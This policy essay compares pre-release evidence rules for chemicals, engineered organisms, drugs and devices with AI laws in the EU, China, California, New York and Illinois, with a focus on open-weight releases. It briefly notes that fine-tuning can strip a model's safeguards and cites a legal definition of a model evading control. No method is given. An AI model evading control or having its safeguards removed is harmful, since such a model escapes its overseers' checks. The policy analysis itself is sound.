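For decades, makers of chemicals, engineered organisms and medicines have had to supply evidence before releasing them. In each case the company pays for the tests. The rules differ mainly in how closely a regulator examines the results before release.

| Product and rule | When a company may go ahead | How long permission lasts |
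|---|---|---|
| Chemical, EU registration | Three weeks after filing, unless the agency finds the file incomplete | No fixed limit |
| New chemical, US notice | Once the regulator has reached a finding about the risk | No fixed limit |
| Engineered organism, EU consent | Once an authority has consented in writing | Ten years at most, renewable |
| New drug, US approval | Once the regulator has approved the application | No fixed limit |
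| Device similar to an earlier one, US clearance | Once the regulator agrees that it is similar enough | No fixed limit |

### Registering a chemical in the European Union

The EU's main chemicals law is *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). Under the older rules, authorities had to work out which of roughly 100,000 existing chemicals were dangerous. REACH moved that job to companies. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", forbids companies to make or import a substance they were required to register but have not. Companies register with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and the duty starts at one tonne of a substance a year.

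The company files a dossier covering the substance's identity, manufacture, uses and hazard classification, with guidance on safe use and a summary of the test results. Companies that register the same substance normally file their test data jointly, which spreads the cost and avoids repeating animal experiments. A company may replace a test with other evidence, such as a computer prediction or read-across, which uses results from a chemically similar substance.

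The amount of evidence rises with the amount of the substance:

- From 1 tonne a year, most new substances need basic data on physical properties and short-term toxicity.
- From 10 tonnes, the company adds further tests and a chemical safety report, which assesses the hazards and, for dangerous substances, how people and the environment will be exposed.
- From 100 tonnes, it also proposes longer studies, for example of effects on unborn offspring.
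- From 1,000 tonnes, it proposes the most demanding studies, which can include tests for cancer.

At the top two levels, the dossier needs only proposals for the longer animal studies, because ECHA first decides whether they are necessary. A company can therefore sell hundreds of tonnes a year before anyone has done the studies.

ECHA has three weeks to check that a new dossier contains every required part and that the company has paid the fee. Article 20 excludes any assessment of "the quality or the adequacy" of the data from this check. If ECHA raises no objection in that time, the company may start making or importing the substance, although nobody has approved it. ECHA later examines a share of the dossiers more closely and can order missing tests, and governments can propose restricting a substance or requiring authorisation for its use. The company has to update its dossier when it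 learns of a new risk or its volume reaches the next level.

Under REACH's exception for research, a company can supply an unregistered substance to a list of named customers for five years, in amounts no larger than needed for the research. ECHA may require that only those customers' staff handle the substance and that the company collect the leftovers for disposal. The arrangement resembles a limited trial of a hosted model, because the company knows who has the product and can get it back.

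### How REACH defines persistence

A chemical's half-life is the time it takes for half of it to break down. Suppose a factory releases one kilogram a day of a substance with a half-life of 60 days. The amount in the environment levels off at about 87 kilograms, which is the daily release multiplied by the half-life and divided by the natural logarithm of 2. If the half-life is ten years, the amount grows for decades and levels off near 5,300 kilograms. If the substance then proves harmful and the factory closes, half of the accumulated amount is still there ten years later.

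REACH therefore treats persistence as a warning sign. *Annex XIII Criteria for the identification of persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic substances* (2011) sets numerical thresholds for persistence and for the bioconcentration factor, which is the concentration of a substance in fish or other aquatic animals divided by its concentration in the surrounding water.

| Property | Persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) | Very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB) |
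|---|---|---|
| Half-life in seawater | Over 60 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine water | Over 40 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in marine sediment | Over 180 days | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine sediment | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Bioconcentration factor | Over 2,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Toxicity | Required, for example long-term effects on aquatic life below 0.01 milligrams per litre | Not required |

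Exceeding the half-life threshold in one medium is enough to meet the persistence criterion. The last row matters most for AI because a substance that lasts long enough and builds up enough in living things can count as a substance of very high concern even if nobody has shown that it does harm.

Companies start with cheap screening tests. If these suggest that a substance may be persistent, the company has to do more realistic tests in water, soil or sediment. It can skip them if it keeps the substance under strictly controlled conditions and treats it in the dossier as persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) or very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB).

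### Notices in the United States

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wants to make a new chemical sends the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a pre-manufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts. The notice covers the chemical's identity, intended uses, expected volume, by-products and workers' exposure, along with any test data the company already has. The law does not require a minimum set of tests. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that the EPA estimated only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. For the rest, the EPA relied heavily on predictions from similar chemicals.

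Until 2016, a company could start production after the 90 days if the EPA had not acted. Congress changed the law that year to require a finding from the EPA on every new chemical before production starts. If the EPA has too little information to judge the risk, it must issue an order that limits the chemical or requires tests. Unlike the EU, the United States therefore requires a decision before production, but it has no equivalent of the EU's standard dossier.

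Once production starts, the EPA adds the chemical to a national inventory. Other companies can then make it without sending their own notice, unless the EPA has issued a special rule for new uses.

### What the REACH dossiers contained

By the end of 2013, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) had checked more than 1,000 registration dossiers in detail, and 69% failed on at least one point. ECHA's director of evaluation, Leena Ylä-Mononen, gave the figure in an abstract from a workshop at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, included in the institute's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*. ECHA had not chosen most of these dossiers at random, so the failure rate among all dossiers may have been lower.

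In *REACH Compliance* (2015), BfR researchers Springer, Herrmann and colleagues evaluated 1,814 dossiers for existing substances that companies produced in the largest volumes, 1,000 tonnes a year or more. They judged 58% non-compliant and could not decide on 42%. Only one dossier met every requirement they checked. Common faults were tests on a material that did not match the registered substance and studies that did not follow the official guidelines.

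A later German evaluation of 1,814 high-volume chemicals found 32% non-compliant, 31% compliant and the rest uncertain, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant*. The two evaluations must have counted differently, because settling undecided cases could not lower the non-compliant share from 58% to 32%. Even by the lower count, about a third of the chemicals were non-compliant.

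The most informative audit covers the next level down, from 100 to 1,000 tonnes. In *REACH Compliance*, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) screened 2,053 dossiers and examined a random 500 more closely for eight properties, such as mutagenicity and toxicity to aquatic life. On average, 45% of the entries complied, 24% did not, and 31% remained undecided. At least 46% of the dossiers fell short on one or more properties. Less than an eighth of the entries were standard tests of the kind the law describes, and most were substitutes or reasons for not testing.

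Oertel and colleagues accepted 61% of the read-across arguments offered in place of tests and rejected 17%. But they checked the arguments for form rather than scientific quality, so some that passed may still be wrong. When a test is missing, nobody can tell from the dossier whether the chemical is dangerous. Reproductive toxicity was the least clear of the eight, with 76% of entries undecided.

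Dossiers have since improved, but many substances still await full evaluation, according to a summary of ECHA's report on the last five years by EU Transition Pathways, a European Commission website. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) adds that poor data and late updates remain obstacles. Some companies never register at all. In 2,603 checks on imports, inspectors found that a third of the substances in mixtures were not registered, EU Transition Pathways reported in January 2026.

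The United Kingdom has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU, and its regulator had even less data to check. Most dossiers filed there by the end of 2025 contained little data because transitional rules let companies supply it later. The regulator completed 13 compliance checks in 2025, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*.

The three-week rule probably explains part of this. A company that files a weak dossier saves the cost of the tests and can start selling at about the same time as one that files a good dossier. ECHA may find the gaps only after years of sales.

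### How persistent chemicals got through

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are synthetic chemicals that break down so slowly that people call them "forever chemicals". They repel water and grease and withstand heat, which makes them useful in rainwear, non-stick pans, firefighting foam and electronics. Industrial production began in the 1940s. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), there are about 10,000 PFAS, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them. Exposure can cause cancer and reduce fertility. The auditors conclude that EU law is poorly suited to regulating PFAS, that many are still unregulated, and that a third of member states do not check compliance with existing restrictions.

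One gap was that the criteria's thresholds missed some persistent chemicals of concern. PFOA, a PFAS that manufacturers used to make non-stick coatings, stays in human blood for years, but its bioconcentration factor in fish is far below the threshold of 2,000. ECHA could classify it as PBT in 2013 only because Annex XIII allows experts to weigh other evidence, such as measurements in people. Other PFAS accumulate less but travel easily through soil into drinking water, and Annex XIII has no threshold for mobility. *Priorisierte PMT/vPvM-Stoffe in der REACH-Registrierungsdatenbank* (2023), from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), lists 343 registered substances of concern because they are both persistent and mobile. The EU added hazard classes for such substances in 2023, more than 15 years after adopting REACH.

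Another gap was that regulators judged each substance separately. When pressure on PFOA grew, the manufacturer DuPont switched to a related chemical, often called GenX. The EPA reviewed DuPont's pre-manufacture notice and in 2009 issued an order requiring tests and the capture of emissions. Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Legacy and Emerging Perfluoroalkyl Substances Are Important Drinking Water Contaminants*, nevertheless found GenX in North Carolina's Cape Fear River, a source of drinking water downstream from the factory. Part of the explanation is that the EPA had reviewed GenX as a product with an intended use, and its order did not cover GenX produced as a by-product of another process at the same site.

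Polymers (long chains of linked molecules, including many plastics) are a third gap. Under Article 6 of REACH, a company that makes a polymer registers any of the small molecules in the chain that nobody has registered already, but not the polymer itself. Some non-stick coatings are PFAS polymers.

Five European countries have since proposed restricting PFAS as a group. According to the National Law Review, the proposal covers more than 10,000 substances but leaves out a few subgroups that break down completely, because the concern is persistence. Regulators would no longer have to prove that each chemical is harmful, and a manufacturer could not avoid the restriction by switching to a closely related chemical.

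The procedure has been slow. It formally began in July 2021, after more than a year of preparation, and ECHA's second committee gave its final opinion on 19 November 2026, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the legislation should follow in early 2027. All the PFAS that companies released in the meantime will remain in the environment after the restriction takes effect.

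### Engineered organisms

Genetically modified organisms are closer to open-weight models than chemicals or medicines are, in that they can reproduce. Directive 2001/18/EC, the EU's law on releasing such organisms into the environment, therefore requires consent before every release, including experimental ones.

Under the directive's step-by-step principle, a developer works first in a closed laboratory or greenhouse, then in small field trials, then in larger ones, and loosens containment only if the results of each step support the next. For a field trial, the developer files a technical dossier and an environmental risk assessment with the national authority, which has 90 days to reply. For commercial release, the developer files a larger application, which adds a monitoring plan, with one country's authority, and that authority writes an assessment. If another member state or the European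 Commission objects and the parties cannot agree, the decision moves to EU level, with advice from the European Food Safety Authority. A related EU regulation now covers most modified crops for food and feed and requires a similar environmental assessment.

The risk assessment compares the modified organism with the unmodified one it came from. For a crop, the developer has to assess whether the plant is likely to become more persistent than its parent in fields or more invasive in the wild, whether it could pass its new genes to other plants, and what harm could follow. The assessment has to cover delayed and indirect effects as well as immediate ones. Unlike Annex XIII, the directive sets no numerical threshold for persistence, so experts have to judge each case.

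The monitoring plan has two parts. One checks specific assumptions in the risk assessment, such as how far pollen travels. The other, general surveillance, looks for effects that nobody predicted. Consent lasts ten years at most. To continue, a company must apply for renewal at least nine months before consent expires and support its application with monitoring results from actual use.

It is hard to tell how well this has protected the environment, because EU farmers grow very few modified crops. Decisions can take so long that the delay has the same effect as a refusal, without anyone having to justify it. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell an insect-resistant maize for planting, and in 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application.

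Small steps can also turn out to be irreversible. In 2003 the company Scotts grew a herbicide-resistant lawn grass in trial fields in Oregon, under US rules. *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass* (Watrud et al., 2004) reported that its pollen had fertilised other grass up to 21 kilometres away. The grass was still experimental when it escaped, and plants with the resistance gene were still growing wild in Oregon more than a decade later.

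### Medicines

Medicines are the best-known case of pre-market approval. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

A company first tests a new drug on animals. It then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people, and may begin after 30 days if the FDA does not object. Phase I trials usually look for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test whether the drug is safe and works in patients, with the largest trials last. The company submits all the results and manufacturing data in a new drug application, which the FDA uses to decide whether to approve the drug. The FDA can refuse a drug that is safe but doesn't work, because US law has required substantial evidence of effectiveness since 1962.

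The company also pays the FDA a fee, which now exceeds $4 million for an application with clinical data. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) credits these fees with giving the FDA enough reviewers, but warns that they give the industry influence, because the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews.

The FDA's veto changes what companies do long before the agency uses it. Companies run more tests because the FDA demands stronger evidence than they would need to convince themselves. Carpenter and Ezell point out that new drugs also earn more than old ones, so even a very profitable company has a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA. The AI Now Institute adds that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until the FDA gave companies a reason to find out. A company registering a chemical under REACH has weaker reasons to produce good evidence, since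 it can start selling before anyone has judged its file.

The FDA has less power once a drug is on sale. It often approves a drug on condition that the company does further studies, but companies are slow to finish them. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development Times, Clinical Testing, Postmarket Follow-up, and Safety Risks*, followed the 20 therapeutic drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The companies owed 85 further studies, and by 2013 they had fulfilled 26 of these commitments (31%). Some of the others may have been on schedule, because large studies can take more than five years, but doctors were meanwhile prescribing the drugs without the results.

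The same drugs show why late studies are a problem. Companies had tested the effectiveness of those that got a faster review on a median of 104 patients, compared with 580 for the rest. Having less evidence before release is reasonable if more follows, but most of the later evidence for these drugs had not arrived.

Even a completed study may take years to have an effect. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011, on condition that a further trial confirmed the benefit. The trial's results came out in 2019 and showed no benefit. The company did not want to take the drug off the market, and the FDA withdrew approval only in 2023. Still, the FDA could end sales, and patients could stop taking the drug.

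### Medical devices and the similarity route

The maker of a high-risk medical device usually has to prove to the FDA that the device is safe and effective, much as a drug maker does. Most devices that need FDA review take a cheaper route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The company often doesn't need to run trials on patients. In 2025 the FDA charged about $24,000 to review a 510(k) submission, compared with about $540,000 for a full application.

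The new device can then serve as the predicate for the next one. Each device may differ only slightly from its predicate, but the differences add up. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one DePuy artificial hip through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the hip without a clinical study. When DePuy recalled its line of these hips in 2010, surgeons had already implanted about 93,000 worldwide. The recall stopped new implants, but patients whose hips failed needed surgery to replace them.

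*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) found that 80 of the 113 most serious device recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved devices cleared through the 510(k) route. These recalls show that a device can be similar to an older one and still be capable of causing death or serious injury. Far more devices use this route, so the count is not evidence that it is more dangerous per device.

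### What carries over to AI

REACH requires more evidence about a substance that lasts, and the PFAS proposal would restrict thousands of substances largely for that reason. A rule for AI could likewise require more evidence from a developer that plans to publish a model's weights than from one that plans to host the same model. Persistence alone would be too broad a trigger, because it would cover every small open-weight model that transcribes speech. Annex XIII avoids this problem by requiring a persistent substance also to accumulate in living things to count as vPvB, and to both accumulate and be toxic to count as PBT. For a model, the additional property could be some level of dangerous capability.

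**Data duties on the producer.** All these regimes make the company pay for the evidence. This makes sense for AI too, since the developer knows the model best and profits from it. The REACH audits suggest that a duty to file is not enough. Someone also has to judge the quality of the file, and for open weights that has to happen before release. If ECHA orders a missing test after five years, a factory can still stop production, but a developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. For the same reason, a promise of further studies after release is worth less for an open-weight model than for a drug.

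REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, sets testing requirements in tiers based on tonnage, a rough measure of exposure, so a company does more tests as its volume grows. Downloads would be the obvious equivalent for AI, but nobody knows before release how many there will be. By the time a model had enough downloads to reach a higher tier, the extra test results could no longer change the decision to publish it. Tiers for open weights therefore need to depend on something the developer can measure beforehand, such as the model's abilities or the computing power used to train it, which some AI laws already use.

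**Expiry of consent.** The ten-year limit on engineered organisms requires a company to return with fresh evidence. JD Supra's *REACHing For Resilience* describes a similar EU proposal to limit chemical registrations under REACH to ten years, so that they keep up with changing knowledge. But the Commission dropped the whole revision of REACH in April 2026, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). For a hosted model, expiry would work as it does for a crop, though ten years would be far too long. For an open-weight model, it could only stop the developer distributing more copies. It would be more useful to put an expiry date on the evidence, so that a developer could not publish weights on the strength of year-old tests that predated better methods of removing safeguards.

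AI regulators will be tempted to approve new models because they are similar to earlier ones, since developers release new versions every few months and testing each from scratch is expensive. The hip implant case shows the danger of comparing each version only with the one before. A regulator could limit this danger by comparing every version with the last model that went through full testing.

Other parts of these regimes have no counterpart in AI. Drug regulators know roughly which harms to look for, such as liver damage, whereas the harms a general-purpose model can cause depend on what people use it for. The most important gap is the lack of a standard measure of persistence. Before a chemical is sold, two laboratories can test it in the same kind of soil and get similar half-lives. A model file does not decay, so its half-life would be infinite whether the model was harmless or dangerous.

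Models differ in how long people go on using them and how many derivatives people make from them. Researchers have measured parts of this. Lambert and Brand tracked Llama's falling share of use, and Xu and colleagues calculated how quickly licence restrictions disappear from one generation of derivatives to the next. These figures describe what people did after release, mostly on a few websites. They depend on what rivals published next and how cheap hardware became, so a developer could not have obtained them by testing the model.

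The directive on engineered organisms is a more realistic model because it requires a comparison instead of a number. A developer could assess whether a new AI model is likely to spread further or stay in use longer than existing open-weight models, for instance because it runs on cheaper hardware or is easier to fine-tune. Reviewers would disagree about this comparison more often than chemists disagree about a half-life.

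## What must AI developers already file, and when?

Developers of the largest AI models must already provide some evidence under the EU's AI Act, China's rules on generative AI services and a California law. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government runs a voluntary testing scheme and has signed a voluntary accord with six companies. No AI law resembles REACH, which requires a dossier for almost every chemical that companies sell in quantity.

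| Rule | What the developer files, and with whom | When | Must anyone consent? | Are open weights covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A notice, a safety framework and a report on the model, with the Commission's AI Office | Mostly by the day of release | No | Yes, above a computing threshold |
| China's generative AI measures | A security assessment and details of the algorithm, with the internet regulator | Before a public service opens | Yes, in practice | Only if someone runs a public service on them |
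| California's SB 53 | A report on the developer's own website, and summaries of risks from internal use, with a state office | By the day of release, and every three months | No | Yes, above a higher threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same, plus a statement of who owns the company | By the day of release, and every two years | No | Yes, above the same threshold as California |
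| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | Much the same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Before release, and every year | No | Yes, above the same threshold as California |
| US cyber testing (voluntary) | Access to the model, for federal agencies | Up to 30 days before selected partners get it | No | Apparently not |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No filing reported; auditors' findings go to the company's board | Not tied to release | No | No separate rule reported |

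In practice, only China requires a regulator's approval before a launch, and its rules cover public services rather than model weights. Only the EU's rules require anything extra for irreversible releases, and they state it in general terms.

### Which models the EU's rules cover

The AI Act's duties depend on what a model can do and how much computation its training took, measured in floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that took ten times that much computation but can only transcribe speech does not count, so its developer could publish the weights without filing anything under these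 rules.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed this threshold or will cross it. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

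A developer can work out this number before release, but the European Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters the model uses at each step, multiplied by the number of text fragments it learns from. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments for the model on which DeepSeek built R1. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, although R1 was close to the frontier when it came out. The Commission could designate such a model, but this would influence the release only if it happened before the developer published the weights.

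### The open-source exemption

Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that implements these rules. Developers must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the documentation, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

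To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, provide access free of charge, and license the model so that anyone can use, change and redistribute it. A research-only licence does not meet these conditions, and neither does a licence like Meta's for Llama, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

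The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer cannot avoid the safety duties by publishing such a model's weights. For other models, the exemption mostly removes paperwork about things outsiders can inspect. As a result, the AI Office may know little about a small open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous.

### The Model Report

Under the EU AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act sets no deadline for submitting test results. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025 that the European Commission accepts as one way of complying. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did that month, must show the Commission that it complies by other means.

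artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lays out the order of filings for a company that signs. Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release, the developer completes a Safety and Security Framework, which is its general plan for assessing and controlling risks. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The developer runs lighter tests at set points during development and a full risk assessment before release, then sends the AI Office a Model Report.

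The Model Report is the closest thing in AI law to a dossier. The developer describes in it how the model behaves, which risks it identified, how it tested and reduced them, and what outside evaluators found. The developer must also justify going ahead, with a safety margin that allows for abilities that appear only after testing, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people bypass.

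The overview gives the deadline as before release, but Measure 7.7 of the Code lets a developer acting in good faith delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The delay does little harm with a hosted model, which the developer can still restrict when the evidence arrives, but people could have been copying an open-weight model's weights for three weeks by then. The three weeks under REACH come before a company may start selling.

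The AI Office doesn't have to respond to a report, even one filed on time. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and may release the model before anyone at the AI Office has read it. This is registration rather than pre-market approval, and it has the same weakness as REACH, because no regulator has to judge the evidence before release.

### What the EU asks of open weights

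Recital 112, part of the Act's preamble, states that early notice matters most for planned open-source releases, because the rules become harder to enforce once the model is out. Although this is an argument about irreversibility, the Act requires only the same two-week notice for open releases as for hosted models.

Measure 5.1 of the Code goes further, requiring safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer plans to release the model. A strict reading would demand a lot of open-weight developers, because Casper and colleagues concluded that enough fine-tuning undoes any model's built-in safeguards. A developer would then have to show that the model is acceptably safe without them. But the Code does not specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard must survive, so two developers could read the measure very differently and both believe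 they comply.

Publishing a model's weights lightens some of the developer's duties. The developer no longer has to protect the weights from theft, because they are already public. It must still monitor the model, but of the methods that artificialintelligenceact.eu lists, it is left mainly with watching code repositories and social media and asking users to report problems.

Signatories must also report serious incidents quickly, for example within two days if they affect critical infrastructure. A developer that hosts its model may find such an incident in its own records, but an open-weight developer will probably have to rely on news reports, which help only if someone can identify the model the attacker used.

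### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new releases since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

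An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not remove the copies that people already have. The fine is therefore the more useful of the two powers over open weights, because the threat of it may make a developer more careful before release. It does less to deter a small developer with little turnover in Europe.

Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and reported a training run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. If Meta completes a risk assessment at the deadline, it will come three years after people started downloading the model. The assessment might still be useful to people defending against misuse, but it cannot affect the release.

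### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another developer's model can take on the duties of a provider, the Act's word for whoever puts a model on the market. Under the guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it does not have to document the original training.

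For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold for counting as a provider is nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than most developers have ever used on a model. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so none of the accounts that 10a Labs found posting models without safeguards is likely to count as a provider, however dangerous its models are.

A lower threshold would have required risk assessments from thousands of hobbyists and small companies that fine-tune models for harmless purposes. Few of them could write one, and the AI Office could not read that many. But under the current threshold, the original developer's assessment is usually the only one the Act requires for a whole family of derivatives. If that assessment covers only the model as published, nobody has to examine what people can turn it into.

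### China's filing regime

China's main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Regulators interpret this condition broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots.

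China's registration procedure for AI services works much like pre-market approval. Local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) review the file, and can test the model, before the service joins a public list. The list had 302 services at the end of 2024. A company that builds an application on a listed model can usually use a simpler local procedure.

The evidence is more standardised in China than in Europe. A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, which a national standard has since replaced, required the provider to prepare at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks. Testers would sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer.

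Most of the 31 risks concern the content of answers, such as political subversion, discrimination or the disclosure of business secrets. The questions test how a service behaves with its safeguards in place. They reveal very little about what a skilled attacker could do with the weights after removing those safeguards, which is the evidence most needed before an irreversible release.

Publishing weights does not appear to trigger these duties by itself. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop generative AI but do not offer it to the public in mainland China, and the Measures never mention weights. On this reading, a Chinese company could upload a model to Hugging Face without an assessment, although anyone who then used it to run a public chatbot in China would have to file. Many large Chinese developers go through the procedure anyway because they run their own chatbots, but they do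 so for the hosted service, which they can still correct. This gap matters well beyond China because most new derivatives are now based on Alibaba's Qwen models.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's and about thirty times the estimated training compute of the model behind DeepSeek R1.

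A developer must publish a transparency report on its own website "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new model. If the company had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. No state agency has to receive or approve the report. Because the developer may publish it at the same time as the weights, people outside the company may have no chance to object before the first download.

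A frontier developer with less revenue must report only seven basic facts, none of which concerns risk: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. The requirements are lighter for smaller companies to avoid burdening them, but the threat of lawsuits also gives these companies the least incentive to test.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition excludes risk from information that is already public in similar form "from a source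 other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's model. This is a stricter version of marginal risk than many defenders of open weights would accept, but it prevents two developers from each citing the other's model to discount the risk of their own.

The law covers open weights because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying. But it requires nothing more when the developer cannot recall the model. Large developers must publish a framework on ten topics, including how they set risk thresholds and review safeguards before a release. None of the ten covers how well safeguards would work once someone has the weights, and the cybersecurity topic applies only to unreleased weights.

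The law mostly does not cover people who modify models. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, so fine-tuning someone else's model does not make a person a frontier developer.

The state receives two kinds of document directly. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These confidential summaries may give the state early notice of a dangerous model before its release. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

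A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is illegal unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. The penalty cannot exceed $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of developing a leading model. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details if it keeps the unredacted version for five years.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose it, and government bodies check what they claim. The study's assessment of that checking after a year is cautious. California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also has to settle which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should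 be and how officials should sort the incident reports. That such basic matters are still open after a year suggests the state has so far relied mostly on trust. One author now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, which gives them inside knowledge of the system.

### New York and Illinois

IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that New York's law was originally quite different from California's, but legislators amended it in March 2026 to match. The official page for the law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), lists 1 January 2027 as its effective date. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties can reach $3 million for each repeat violation.

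The main addition in the amended text from the New York State Senate is a requirement similar to a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, but nothing about the model, so officials can use it to find whom to call after an incident but not to judge whether a release is safe. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change, and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

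The Illinois House of Representatives voted 110 to 0 for the state's law (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law largely copies the other two and is the first state law to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). LegiScan and the law firm Latham & Watkins both say the transparency report is due before the model is released, and neither mentions California's option of publishing it at the same time.

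Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains how the audits will work from January 2028. Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It also sends the redacted copy to two state offices.

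Audits improve on self-reporting because a company that expects one has less reason to write a framework and ignore it. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, not whether a particular model is safe. The timing also suits hosted models better than open-weight ones. If an audit in December finds that a developer skipped half its tests in March, the developer of a hosted model can run them and restrict the model if necessary, while an open-weight developer can only do better with its next release.

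CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus in these laws, centred on publishing safety frameworks. Agreement among the states makes compliance cheaper, since a company can write one framework for all of them. It also means all three have the same gap for irreversible releases.

### Federal testing in the United States

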